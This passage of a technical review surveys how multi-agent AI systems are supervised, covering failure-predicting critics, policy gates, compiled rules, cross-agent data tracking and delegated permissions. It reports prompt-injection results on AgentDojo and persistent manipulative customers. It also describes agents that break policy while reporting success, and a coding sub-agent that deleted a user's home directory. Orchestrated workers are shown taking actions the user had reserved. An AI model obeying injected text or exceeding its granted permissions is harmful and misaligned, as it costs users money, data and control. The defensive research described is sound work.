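On the full GAIA question set, AWorld answered 60.0% correctly using an average of 128,270 tokens, while the supervised smolagents system answered 50.9% correctly using 371,120. AWorld relies more on external tools, and the token count leaves out the work those tools do. Even so, a developer whose system uses too many tokens may gain more from improving its tools than from adding a supervisor.

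### When interventions do more harm than good

The strongest evidence against routine intervention comes from another experiment with smolagents. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict, during a run, whether the agent would fail. The critic did this very well, scoring 0.94 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every failing case ranks above every successful one.

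When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. Both methods lowered the success rate on GAIA with all three agent models, at best from 18.9% to 14.5% with Qwen-3-8B, from 34.4% to 31.1% with GLM-4.7 and from 46.7% to 16.7% with MiniMax-M2.1. This test covered only 30 questions, but the interventions also never raised the success rate on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate there fell from 64.0% to 38.5% at best.

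An accurate critic can do this much damage because predicting failure and preventing it are different problems. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own. Let $r$ be the recovery rate, the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the disruption rate, the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

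Intervention therefore helps only if the failure rate $p$ is greater than $d/(r+d)$. In a trial on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, Vasudev and colleagues estimated the recovery rate $r$ at 12% and the disruption rate $d$ at 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed about 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a gain, and in the full test the best method raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. With the same recovery and disruption rates, intervention would lower the success rate of an agent that failed half the time by 22 percentage points.

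Much of the harm came from the interruption itself. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the agent alone succeeded 57.0% of the time. Success fell to 51.0% with the critic at its standard setting, and to 49.0% when the system interrupted equally often but at random. With a simple rule that allowed no interventions until after the fifth step, success was 53.0%. Nearly all the damage came from interruptions at the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and abandoned it.

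Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the supervisor before deploying it. This is sensible, but that many tasks may be too few for an agent that almost always succeeds or almost always fails. In the ALFWorld trial, the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks in each run, so the estimate of the disruption rate is based on very few cases.

These results don't directly contradict those of Lin and colleagues, because the interventions were very different. A warning that failure is likely includes no advice on what to do differently, whereas SupervisorAgent reacts to visible problems and can suggest a specific remedy. But better advice doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the general warning with an explanation of what seemed wrong, Qwen-3-8B improved from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its unsupervised score, and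 MiniMax-M2.1 fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%. The agent's own model wrote the explanations, so a stronger supervisor might have done better.

Lin and colleagues' supervisor may also have rescued some runs and disrupted others, even though the total number of correct answers stayed at 84. The supervised system answered two fewer questions correctly at GAIA's middle level and two more at the hardest, though some of these changes may be random. Together, the two experiments provide stronger evidence that supervisors reduce waste than that they increase the number of correct answers.

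### Newer ways to choose when to intervene

Several systems from 2026 try to limit unnecessary interventions. *MAS-Gate* (2026) describes a trained "Editor" that checks each agent's work before the next agent uses it. The Editor may change something at most once per run. Its training reward is based on how the run it changed compares with the same run left alone, minus a penalty for intervening. The reward therefore measures whether an intervention helped, which the critic's accuracy at predicting failure did not. The method needs two runs with the same beginning, which are hard to arrange for long exchanges with many tool calls.

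*Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a monitor that learns rules from complete records of past runs but has to apply them to a run still in progress. The developer sets an error budget, a limit that controls the balance between false interventions and missed problems. This budget is more useful than a fixed test like "every eighth step" if the developer knows roughly how harmful a false intervention is. The budget doesn't specify how to intervene without disrupting the agent.

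*AgentTether* (2026) addresses that problem by requiring the supervisor to choose the least disruptive response. Once the agent has completed all the expected corrections, the supervisor stops intervening. It can also warn about an unexpected destructive operation, but it checks tool calls after the tool has run, so the warning may come too late to prevent the damage.

Another approach is to rewind the run. *Dittany* (2026) describes an earlier system, MARS, that combines rollback with guided repair and tries several possible repairs. Rewinding is easy when the agent has only written text. In the refund service, rewinding could restore the agent's history but couldn't recover money that had already left the shop's account.

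Supervision can make a run faster. *MCAIR* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the numbers an agent's model computes while processing text, instead of using a second language model to read the transcript. In tests that concentrated on failures, average run time fell by 26.8% with Qwen3-8B and 17.7% with Gemma3-12B, and token use fell by 33.0% and 20.9%, respectively. Correction often made the agent stop earlier. These savings may not carry over to ordinary use, because runs that are going well have less waste to cut. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

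Most of this evidence comes from controlled tests. *Wink* (2026), which studies misbehaviour by coding agents in large-scale industrial use, makes the same point about earlier systems that intervene during a run. Benchmark questions have known answers, and a wrong intervention results in only one failed question. In a company, a wrong intervention may also delay a customer or interrupt a job that other people depend on.

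### Guardian agents in commercial products

Software companies have begun to sell supervision as a security product, sometimes called "guardian agents". On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced new controls for AI agents that work inside companies, as part of the business package Microsoft 365 E7 and Project Perception, a security platform that uses AI agents. Microsoft vice-president Abdo (2026) presented the controls in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* as a way to contain the risk from agents and adapt protection continuously. Microsoft calls these agents "agentic insiders" because they have access to a company's data, tools and systems, according to *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026).

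The announced features go further than SupervisorAgent's four actions. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reports that they will assess the risk from each agent and can block it from making changes, require a person to intervene or shut it down. SupervisorAgent is meant to keep an agent working efficiently, while these controls are meant to contain one that has become dangerous. A system could need both, and good results for one would be little evidence that the other works.

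The supervisors themselves, called Guardian Agents, seem to have been at an earlier stage. MediaPost reported in *Microsoft Builds Controls For 'Insider' Agents To Reduce Risks* (2026) that Microsoft "is building" them, and EconoTimes wrote in *Microsoft Extends Security Oversight to Workplace AI Agents* (2026) that they "would supervise activity". In November, Microsoft made part of Project Perception generally available. In *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, Kovacs (2026) lists four "blue team" agents, which help defend a company's systems, and a Recon Agent, but no Guardian Agents.

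These announcements describe what the products are supposed to do. To judge whether a guardian agent works, a buyer would need to know how many harmful actions it stops, how many legitimate ones it interrupts and how long agents wait for it. Feature lists and SupervisorAgent's token savings don't measure any of these. A company could start by having the guardian record what it would have blocked, without blocking anything, and having staff review a sample of both flagged and unflagged actions. That would reveal missed violations and false rejections, but not how agents react when the guardian interrupts them.

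## Rule-based policy gates before an action

A policy gate can stop a wrong refund before the payment tool runs, whereas SupervisorAgent could comment on it only after the money had been sent. The simplest gates don't use a language model to decide, so a persuasive customer or a confused agent can't change the decision by arguing.

### The decision function

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, a description of software for running agents under a host application's control, write the gate's decision as a function of four inputs:

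$$\text{verdict} = g(\text{tool},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{state},\ \text{policy})$$

A rule-based policy gate checks each proposed call against the system's current state, then allows it, refers it to a person or refuses it. Because fixed rules give repeatable results, a developer can test the gate on old calls and trace any refusal to the rule that caused it.

The shop's refund policy fits into a few lines:

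```
check_refund(call, claim, orders, today):
    order = orders[call.order_id]
    item  = order.items[claim.item_id]

    if order or item is missing:                  ASK staff
    if today - order.delivered > 30 days:         REFUSE "too late"
    if item.refunded + call.amount > item.price:  REFUSE "above item price"
    if call.amount > 200:                         ASK staff
    otherwise:                                    ALLOW
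```

Suppose the payment worker calls `issue_refund(order_id=4471, amount=180)`. The gate finds the order and the headphones, and the delivery 12 days ago is within the first time limit. The shop has refunded nothing so far, but $180 is more than the $80 price, so the gate rejects the call and the payment tool never runs. The worker receives the reason instead of a tool result. If it then proposes $80, the call passes every test. The running total in `item.refunded` also prevents a second $80 refund, but a rule about the combined actions of several workers would need a record of all those actions.

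The order of the tests matters. If the $200 test came first, a request to refund $240 for the headphones would go to a member of staff, who might approve it. Agentao checks absolute prohibitions first, then restrictions for the current run, the host application's rules and the defaults for the chosen mode. If no rule matches, the call runs unless the developer has marked the tool as needing confirmation. Jin and colleagues describe the procedure as conservative, but a new payment tool with no rule and no mark could run unchecked. Asking or refusing by default is safer for tools that move money.

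The weakest line in the example looks up `claim.item_id`. The customer complained in ordinary prose, and some component has to turn "the headphones" into an item number. If the payment worker supplies the number, it can give the speaker's number by mistake, and the gate will approve $100. The shop could have the customer select the item on a form, which takes the agent out of that step. Even then, the gate cannot check whether the headphones are broken.

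### Reference monitors

The idea of a gate that checks every action is much older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A "reference monitor" compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

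- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It always runs.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third requirement exists because a check that nobody can verify gives no grounds for calling the system secure. Anderson showed how an operating system of the time, GCOS III, failed these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended this limit while the system's supervisor program worked on the user's behalf. The supervisor and its supporting software contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to verify.

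The same requirements are useful for judging an agent's gate. A sentence in the payment worker's instructions, such as "never refund more than the item price", meets none of them, because the model may ignore it. Code around `issue_refund` runs whenever an agent uses that tool, but a worker that can also issue store credit or write to the order database can bypass it. An agent that can edit an item's price can change the verdict without changing the rules. A language model used as the checker can't meet the third requirement, because nobody can test it on every possible conversation.

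In an orchestrated system, a policy gate that always runs has to check calls by every worker. Agentao does this by applying the same permission checks to the tools its sub-agents use.

Security engineers usually separate a policy decision from its enforcement. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a policy decision point, which evaluates the policy; a policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision; and a policy information point, which supplies the facts. In the shop, `check_refund` is the decision point, the code that wraps the payment tool is the enforcement point, and the order database is the information point. This separation lets several workers and tools share one set of rules, and the shop can change its 30-day limit in one place. But if the decision point runs as a separate service and goes down, the wrapper must either fail closed, which holds up every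 refund, or fail open, which lets every refund through.

### Silent violations and when gates raise success

A gate is most useful where the tool would carry out a forbidden action. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies this problem on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent handles a simulated customer's requests using tools and a written company policy, and its score depends mainly on the final state of the database. The cancellation tool will cancel a reservation even if the policy forbids it. The tool returns no error and the agent may report success, so the transcript looks fine even though the database is wrong.

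With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent in this way. Some may have been ordinary mistakes, since a wrong database doesn't prove that the agent broke a rule.

Reddy and colleagues added four gates, each a short function that reads the proposed call and the database without changing anything. They block ineligible cancellations, baggage updates that exceed the allowance, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to records that the agent hasn't read. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead. This fail-open design avoids false rejections from bugs and is reasonable in a benchmark, but a shop would probably want a crashed gate to block payments.

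The gates raised success from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five attempts at each. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent handles the same request properly every time, so τ²-bench also reports pass^k. This is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ separate attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at one task, the estimate for that task is

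$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to pick $k$ successful attempts divided by the number of ways to pick any $k$ attempts. If four of five attempts succeed, pass^1 is 80%, pass^2 is 6/10 or 60%, and pass^5 is zero. In the airline test, the agent completed 4 of the 50 tasks on every attempt without gates (a pass^5 of 8.0%) and 13 with them (26.0%).

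Most of the gain came from tasks where a gate refused an action. On those 26 tasks, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

The gates also differed in quality. Judged against the benchmark's reference solutions, the cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals, while the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the gain, but their removal test supports this only weakly. Removing that gate from a set of five lowered success by just 2 points, while removing any of the other four raised it by 3 to 6. Developers should therefore test each gate separately, because a good average can hide a rule that does more harm than good.

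Gates added little in two further tests. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tools already reject many forbidden actions with an error message. The gates duplicated those checks, and success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% on eight tasks, largely because a coding mistake blocked corrected requests that the tools would have accepted. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, another test of tool use, a gate that checked for nonexistent functions refused nothing in 200 cases.

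A gate can raise an agent's success rate when the tool permits a forbidden action, the gate can detect it from the available data, and the agent attempts it. Stronger models attempt forbidden actions less often, but GPT-5.2 still did so in some airline tasks. The gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the gain could plausibly be as small as 0.4 percentage points, and Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the test. A correct refusal prevents the wrong action, but the agent may still not find a permitted one.

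### Compiling a written policy

Engineers can write four gates by hand, but a company policy may have dozens of clauses. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that turns policy text into rules for a gate. Each rule lists an identifier, a type, the tools it guards, a condition and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks the call until its condition holds. If a fact needed to check the condition is missing, a forbidden rule lets the call through, while a precondition rule blocks it.

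The compiler works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing their conditions from a list that a person has prepared. It does this five times.
3. Ordinary code compares each proposed rule with the names and parameters of the tools, repairs or rejects defective rules, and keeps those that win a majority vote across the five attempts.
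4. The compiler writes out the remaining rules and a report of every repair and rejection.

For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a "forbidden" rule that blocks the tool for updating a reservation's flights when the cabin is basic economy.

The third step, static verification, examines the rules without running them, and it proved essential. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation, and the model proposed a rule that blocked every tool until then. This included the two tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated a customer or used any other tool. The compiler removed those two tools from the rule. In the airline policy, a rule requiring customer confirmation covered eight tools that only look up information, so a customer would have had to approve a check of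 a flight's status.

Structural defects like these appeared in 37% of the 79 proposed airline rules and 13% of the 53 retail rules. After the repairs and rejections, and after many duplicates were merged, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test with the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work at all.

A rule can have a valid structure and still mean the wrong thing. One telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler turned it into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues detect such reversals by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. In successful runs, this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. But the replay flags a rule only when it refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs, and it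 missed a narrower fault in the basic-economy rule. The airline lets basic-economy passengers change cabin but not flights, and the rule blocks both because the same tool handles both changes.

Some policy clauses can reasonably be encoded as rules in more than one way. The airline's agents must get explicit confirmation before they update the database, but the policy doesn't specify whether one "yes" covers two changes announced together. The agent without a gate broke the encoded rules in 66.3% of its changes if each change needs its own confirmation, and in 36.8% if one confirmation covers both.

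NOMOS uses the stricter reading, which can frustrate customers. In one run, a customer confirmed a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. The gate blocked the retry because the failed call had used up the confirmation, so the agent gave up and transferred the customer to a person. A gate cannot test a vaguer clause, such as "make reasonable exceptions for loyal customers", and can at most send those cases to staff.

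The compiler can also miss clauses. It proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy, and the gate doesn't enforce the missed clauses.

Despite these gaps, the gate reduced violations. With an open-weight Gemma model as the agent, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate, hand-written set of rules, so they did not judge the gate by its own rules, but the measurement misses violations of any clause that neither set covers.

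In the airline test, the agent also made about a third as many changes, 116 instead of 353. Its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which suggests that the gate didn't achieve a low violation rate just by stopping nearly everything, though for single attempts this gain could be chance. Retail success hardly changed.

### The gate against a model-based verifier

*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a language model as the verifier. Before each call that changes data, the model reads the conversation and the policy, goes through a checklist, and either passes the call or explains what is missing. Yu and colleagues built their own version of this verifier and compared it with the NOMOS gate on 50 airline tasks, with five attempts at each.

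| | No check | NOMOS gate | Model-based verifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average time per run | 20.1 s | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |
| Model calls made by the check | 0 | 0 | 347 |
| pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| pass^5 | 20.0% | 32.0% | 38.0% |

The gate took 3 microseconds per decision on average, so the extra 1.2 seconds per run must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the agent's responses to refusals. Runs with the verifier took 15.8 seconds longer than runs with the gate and included about 1.4 verifier calls each. That is roughly 11 seconds per call, although longer conversations may account for some of it.

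The difference in pass^5 is three tasks out of 50 and could easily be chance. When Yu and colleagues used a locally run model as the verifier, pass^5 fell to 16.0%, significantly below the gate's score. A company that can't send its conversations to an outside provider may therefore do better with rules. But Yu and colleagues work for the company that developed NOMOS, and it hasn't released the code. They also built the version of the verifier they tested against.

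Kang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the verifier, PolicyGuard, but compared it with a different kind of gate. The existing system ToolGuard generates code that examines only a call's arguments. It raised pass^4 from 46% to 52% with GPT 5.4, but lowered it from 72% to 58% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 44% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PolicyGuard raised pass^4 with all three models, by 12, 6 and 12 points respectively.

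Kang and colleagues attribute ToolGuard's losses to blocking legitimate changes, and argue convincingly that such a gate must make mistakes. About two-thirds of the airline's requirements concern procedure, such as whether the agent offered insurance or the customer agreed to the booking. Two identical booking calls can therefore need opposite verdicts, depending on the conversation before them. A gate that receives only the call must give both the same verdict, so it will get one of them wrong.

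This argument doesn't rule out every rule-based gate, because a gate can take some facts from the conversation. NOMOS records these facts from customers' messages and tool results, but never from the agent's claims, so an agent can't get approval by saying that the customer agreed. But the method is crude. In NOMOS's banking tests, a change other than a payment could count as requested if the customer's messages contained a verb such as "update", whatever the customer wanted to update.

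*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. A language model fills in fixed fields, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted document, and fixed rules decide from those fields. Before deployment, a solver (a program that searches for logical counterexamples) looks for combinations of field values that would let the rules break a stated safety requirement. This design prevents the model from approving a call for reasons outside the rules, but a wrong entry can still lead to a wrong verdict, and the agent has to wait while the model fills in some of the fields.

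### When the facts come from an attacker

Gates are particularly useful against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or message that the agent reads. Yu and colleagues tested a gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks. On its banking tasks, the attacker succeeded in 46.5% of runs without the gate and in none with it. Most of this protection came from one rule, which allowed payments only to recipients the customer had named or already paid. The rule blocked payments to the attacker's account however convincing the hidden instructions were.

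The agent still followed some injected instructions. In 8 of 288 runs, it sent money to someone in the customer's payment history, which the rule permits. An attacker who first sent the customer a small sum might also appear in that history and pass as a known contact. The benchmark's attacks can't create such a record, so the count of zero doesn't cover this case.

The same kind of rule works poorly when the agent has to find the recipient itself. In tasks on the messaging service Slack, the agent often has to write to a channel or open a link that it found by reading. The gate can't distinguish these channels and links from an attacker's targets. It again stopped every attack, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. A company could use this rule for payments and have a person confirm unfamiliar message recipients.

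Persistent customers are another difficulty. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, tested retail agents against simulated customers who invented plausible stories and changed tactics after each refusal. Two existing defences reduced the failure rate by only about 8–9% on average. The failure rate includes more than forbidden actions. An agent also fails if it resists the customer but doesn't complete the legitimate part of the request, and blocking a bad call doesn't prevent this second kind of failure.

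### Rules that go out of date

A gate keeps enforcing its old rules after the policy has changed. Suppose the shop extends its return period to 60 days for Christmas and updates only the text that the agents read. The agents will offer refunds on day 45 and the gate will refuse them. If the shop shortens the period instead, the gate will allow refunds that the policy now forbids, and staff may not notice because no error appears.

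Keeping each rule's source sentence, as NOMOS does, helps staff find the rules they need to revise. Recompiling is cheap, since compiling the airline policy took 40 model calls and cost $1.02 with a commercial model. Reviewing the new rules probably takes more effort because recompiling can introduce new mistakes.

If the shop later adds a tool for issuing store credit, the existing refund rule won't cover it. NOMOS repeats some of its checks whenever it loads a set of rules and can drop rules that depend on a tool that no longer exists, but it can't detect missing rules this way.

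Zhang and colleagues tested rules on unfamiliar work by developing a set on AgentDojo and applying it to AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.0% under rules developed for AgentDyn and 76.7% with no defence. Before a company changes its rules or tools, it can replay recent calls through the old and new versions of the gate and have staff review every call where the verdicts differ.

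## Policies that span several agents, and actions no gate sees

A policy gate usually checks one call at a time, so when several agents share a job, calls that each pass the gate can together violate a policy. Some actions also take effect without passing through any gate.

### Allowed calls with a forbidden result

Suppose a customer complains about three orders at once, and the orchestrator gives each order to a different payment worker. Each worker proposes a refund of $150. Staff must approve refunds above $200, so the gate allows all three, and the customer receives $450 without staff review. The running total in the shop's gate doesn't help, because it counts the refunds for a single item.

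In the other case, the fraud worker copies a customer's home address from the customer database into a note in the shared case file. Later, a claims worker emails the headphone manufacturer to ask it to reimburse the shop, and includes the note. The gate on the email tool allows the message because the recipient is approved. The claims worker never opened the customer database, so it has no record of where the address came from.

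*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in an example where an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts it in a budget report and a sales agent sends it to an outside customer. *AgentFlow* (2026) presents a tool that analyses agent programs before they run and treats shared memory, like messages and handoffs, as a route for data. In the refund service, a developer who monitored only the messages would miss the case file.

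### One running total for all workers

To stop the three refunds, the shop needs one total per customer that covers every payment worker. The gate has to reserve the money before the payment runs, because three workers that check the total at the same moment may all find that it is zero. The first refund then reserves $150, and the second goes to staff because it would bring the total to $300. If a payment fails, the gate cancels the reservation.

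Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, tested a shared ledger of this kind in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company was willing to risk losing $250,000 in a day. A price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. Gates that checked each order separately approved every purchase, and the agents exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With the ledger, they never exceeded it. Without a ledger, ten agents stayed within the limit, while a thousand reached 48 times the limit.

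The ledger achieved this by admitting only 14% of the purchases that followed the alert. Once the budget ran out, ordinary purchases also had to wait for the next period. The ledger also relied on a correct estimate of what each purchase might lose. When the estimates were half the true figure, 32% of runs exceeded the limit. A refund ledger would avoid this problem, since the shop knows the exact amount of each refund.

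Per-worker spending limits don't replace the ledger. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing permissions between agents, treats a budget as a limit on one permission and leaves total spending to the surrounding software. Three workers with $200 limits could therefore spend $600 together. In *Token Budgets* (2026), four sub-agents shared a budget of five cents and spent four in total. But the money went to whichever agent requested it first, so one agent made 11 calls and another made two.

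### How FORGE follows data from agent to agent

A running total can't prevent the address from being leaked. To do that, the gate needs a record of where the email's text came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that keeps such a record.

Small pieces of code around the model calls and tool calls record each message, tool call and tool result as an event. For each new event, they also record which earlier events went into it. In the refund service, the main events would be:

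1. The database returns the customer's account to the fraud worker.
2. The fraud worker writes its note in the case file.
3. The case file returns the note to the claims worker.
4. The claims worker proposes an email to the manufacturer.

Each event depends on the one before it. The link between the second and third events is the easiest to miss, because the two workers never exchange a message. The developer would have to make sure that reading a note creates a link to the event that wrote it.

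FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. In plainer notation, a rule for the shop could be:

```
customer_data(e)  if  e is a result from the customer database
customer_data(e)  if  e depends on an event f, and customer_data(f)

REFUSE(a)         if  a sends text outside the shop, and customer_data(a)
```

The second line refers to itself, so it applies at every link in the chain, however many agents there are. It carries the label from the account to the note, then to the claims worker, and then to the email.

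When the claims worker proposes the email, FORGE holds the call until the record it keeps includes everything the email depends on. It then applies the rules to the call, the worker's verified identity and the recorded events. If any rule forbids the call, FORGE refuses it, even if another rule permits it. If no rule applies, FORGE follows the developer's default. Here FORGE refuses the call, so the email tool never runs, and the worker receives an explanation.

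As written, the rule is too strict because it would also refuse the shop's reply to the customer, which depends on the same account. The shop could exempt messages to the customer whose data they contain. The rule in Palumbo and colleagues' main example instead refuses an outside message only if it depends on both sensitive data and untrusted input, such as a document from another company. That rule is aimed at prompt injection and could miss an accidental leak.

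False rejections remain even with better rules, because FORGE assumes that a model's reply depends on everything the model has read. Once the claims worker has read the note, all its later messages carry the customer-data label, even those that don't use the note.

### What FORGE stopped and what it cost

Palumbo and colleagues compared agents with and without FORGE in several tests. "Violations" in the table means successful attacks, except in the drug-safety test, where it means database queries made without approval.

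| Test | Violations, without → with FORGE | Task success, without → with FORGE | Average time, without → with FORGE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Secret files, 5 trials | 5 → 0 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 5.3 s → 7.6–11.1 s |
| Drug-safety research, 15 trials | 40 → 0 | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 | 59.4 s → 67.3 s |
| AgentDojo, rules on each argument | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 s → 7.7 s |
| AgentDojo, rules on everything read | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% | 5.9 s → 10.2 s |
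| τ²-bench airline | not reported | 74.7% → 81.5% | 67.1 s → 70.7 s |
| τ²-bench retail | not reported | 86.3% → 87.4% | 63.8 s → 63.6 s |

The drug-safety test is the only one of these with several agents. Five agents worked together, and one of them needed approval before it could query a US government database of drug labels. Approval from an earlier session didn't count. With FORGE, the agents still tried 40 times to query the database without approval. Each time they were refused, obtained approval and tried again, which accounts for most of the extra eight seconds.

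With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.72 milliseconds, including communication with the agent. Most of the delay comes from what agents do after a refusal.

On AgentDojo, both sets of rules prevented nearly all the attacks, but the stricter set halved task success compared with the other. The stricter set refuses any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. The more permissive set checks where each argument came from, so it can allow a payment to a recipient the user named even if the agent has also read a suspicious document. With a simpler defence, in which a model chose the permitted tools based on the user's request, 3.1% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 73.4% of ordinary tasks, so this defence may be the better choice for low-risk work.

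FORGE can also add up quantities across a run. In one demonstration, it stops a coding agent from making further edits once more than 1,000 lines of changes await a security scan. A similar rule could add up refunds, but it might fail for refunds made at the same time, because FORGE waits only for events that the proposed action depends on, and three parallel refunds don't depend on each other. The shop would still need a ledger that reserves the money.

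OpenAgentFlow, by Chen and colleagues, records protected values, such as phone numbers, when a tool returns them, and checks every agent's later actions for them. On 300 test cases, it blocked 95.4% of the forbidden actions and 7.8% of the permitted ones. It sometimes missed values that had changed form and blocked harmless numbers that resembled protected ones. This method avoids labeling everything an agent writes after reading sensitive data, but it is weaker when an agent rephrases what it has read.

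When Chen and colleagues gave an existing monitor, AgentSpec, the session's history, it judged 93% of the same cases correctly, compared with 94% for OpenAgentFlow. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from sharing the history, whichever system uses it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also checks requests against earlier actions. The system made 99% of its decisions in 0.24 milliseconds or less, but task success on AgentDojo fell by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings. As with FORGE, lost work was a bigger drawback than the time spent checking.

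### Narrower permissions for each worker

A shop can also limit the damage by giving each worker only the permissions its subtask needs. The lookup worker has to read order 4471 but not issue refunds. Without refund permission, it can't pay anyone, even if a malicious complaint misleads it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an agent that only has to summarise something should not inherit permission to change data.

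In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full file-system access, which the user's request had not authorised.

The basic rule is that an agent can't pass on a permission it doesn't have. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, express it as a comparison of sets:

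$$O_{\text{child}} \subseteq O_{\text{parent}}, \qquad L_{\text{child}} \subseteq L_{\text{parent}}, \qquad S_{\text{child}} \subseteq S_{\text{parent}}$$

Here $O$ is the set of permitted operations, $L$ the kinds of data and $S$ the permitted destinations. The symbol $\subseteq$ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The worker's purpose must also fall within its parent's purpose. If the lookup worker tries to create a helper that can issue refunds, the check fails before the helper starts.

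A program outside the models must make this check, because a model that has read malicious instructions might approve its own request. Tran-Truong and colleagues use a monitor that also cancels every permission derived from a cancelled one, so a worker can't continue after the customer withdraws the complaint. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a check that starts with the last agent and works back to the original grant. At each step, it verifies the signature, confirms that the permission didn't grow and looks for a cancellation.

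*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) found that the common frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen have no built-in limits on delegated authority, which leaves developers to add their own. In the paper's simulation, a compromised sub-agent with a shared credential could take all 8,100 available actions, compared with 1.5 on average when it had a narrow permission. The gap is this large because the simulation gave the shared credential access to everything, so it doesn't measure the risk in a real company. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells controls on delegated authority.

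The set rule prevents permissions from growing, but it doesn't ensure that they are small. Someone still has to decide what each worker needs, and Xu and colleagues found that agents do this badly. They gave agents 600 office tasks, with no attacker involved, in which the user had reserved certain actions, such as sending a payment, for later approval. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one level of orchestrators above the workers and 19.8% with three. When the user's restriction was lost, it was lost at the first handoff more than 70% of the time.

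A stronger orchestrator didn't solve this. When GPT-5.6 Sol directed workers running on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the system took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% when Sol filled every role. The restriction disappeared about as often in both systems, but workers running on Sol usually avoided the reserved actions anyway.

Xu and colleagues then tested two remedies. In the first, a separate model turned the user's original request into a policy, and the system checked every call against it. This reduced the number of reserved actions for every model, while task completion fell by only 1.6 percentage points. In the second, each agent passed a policy to the next and could only make it stricter. This prevented every reserved action but blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required, because agents couldn't predict what later workers would need.

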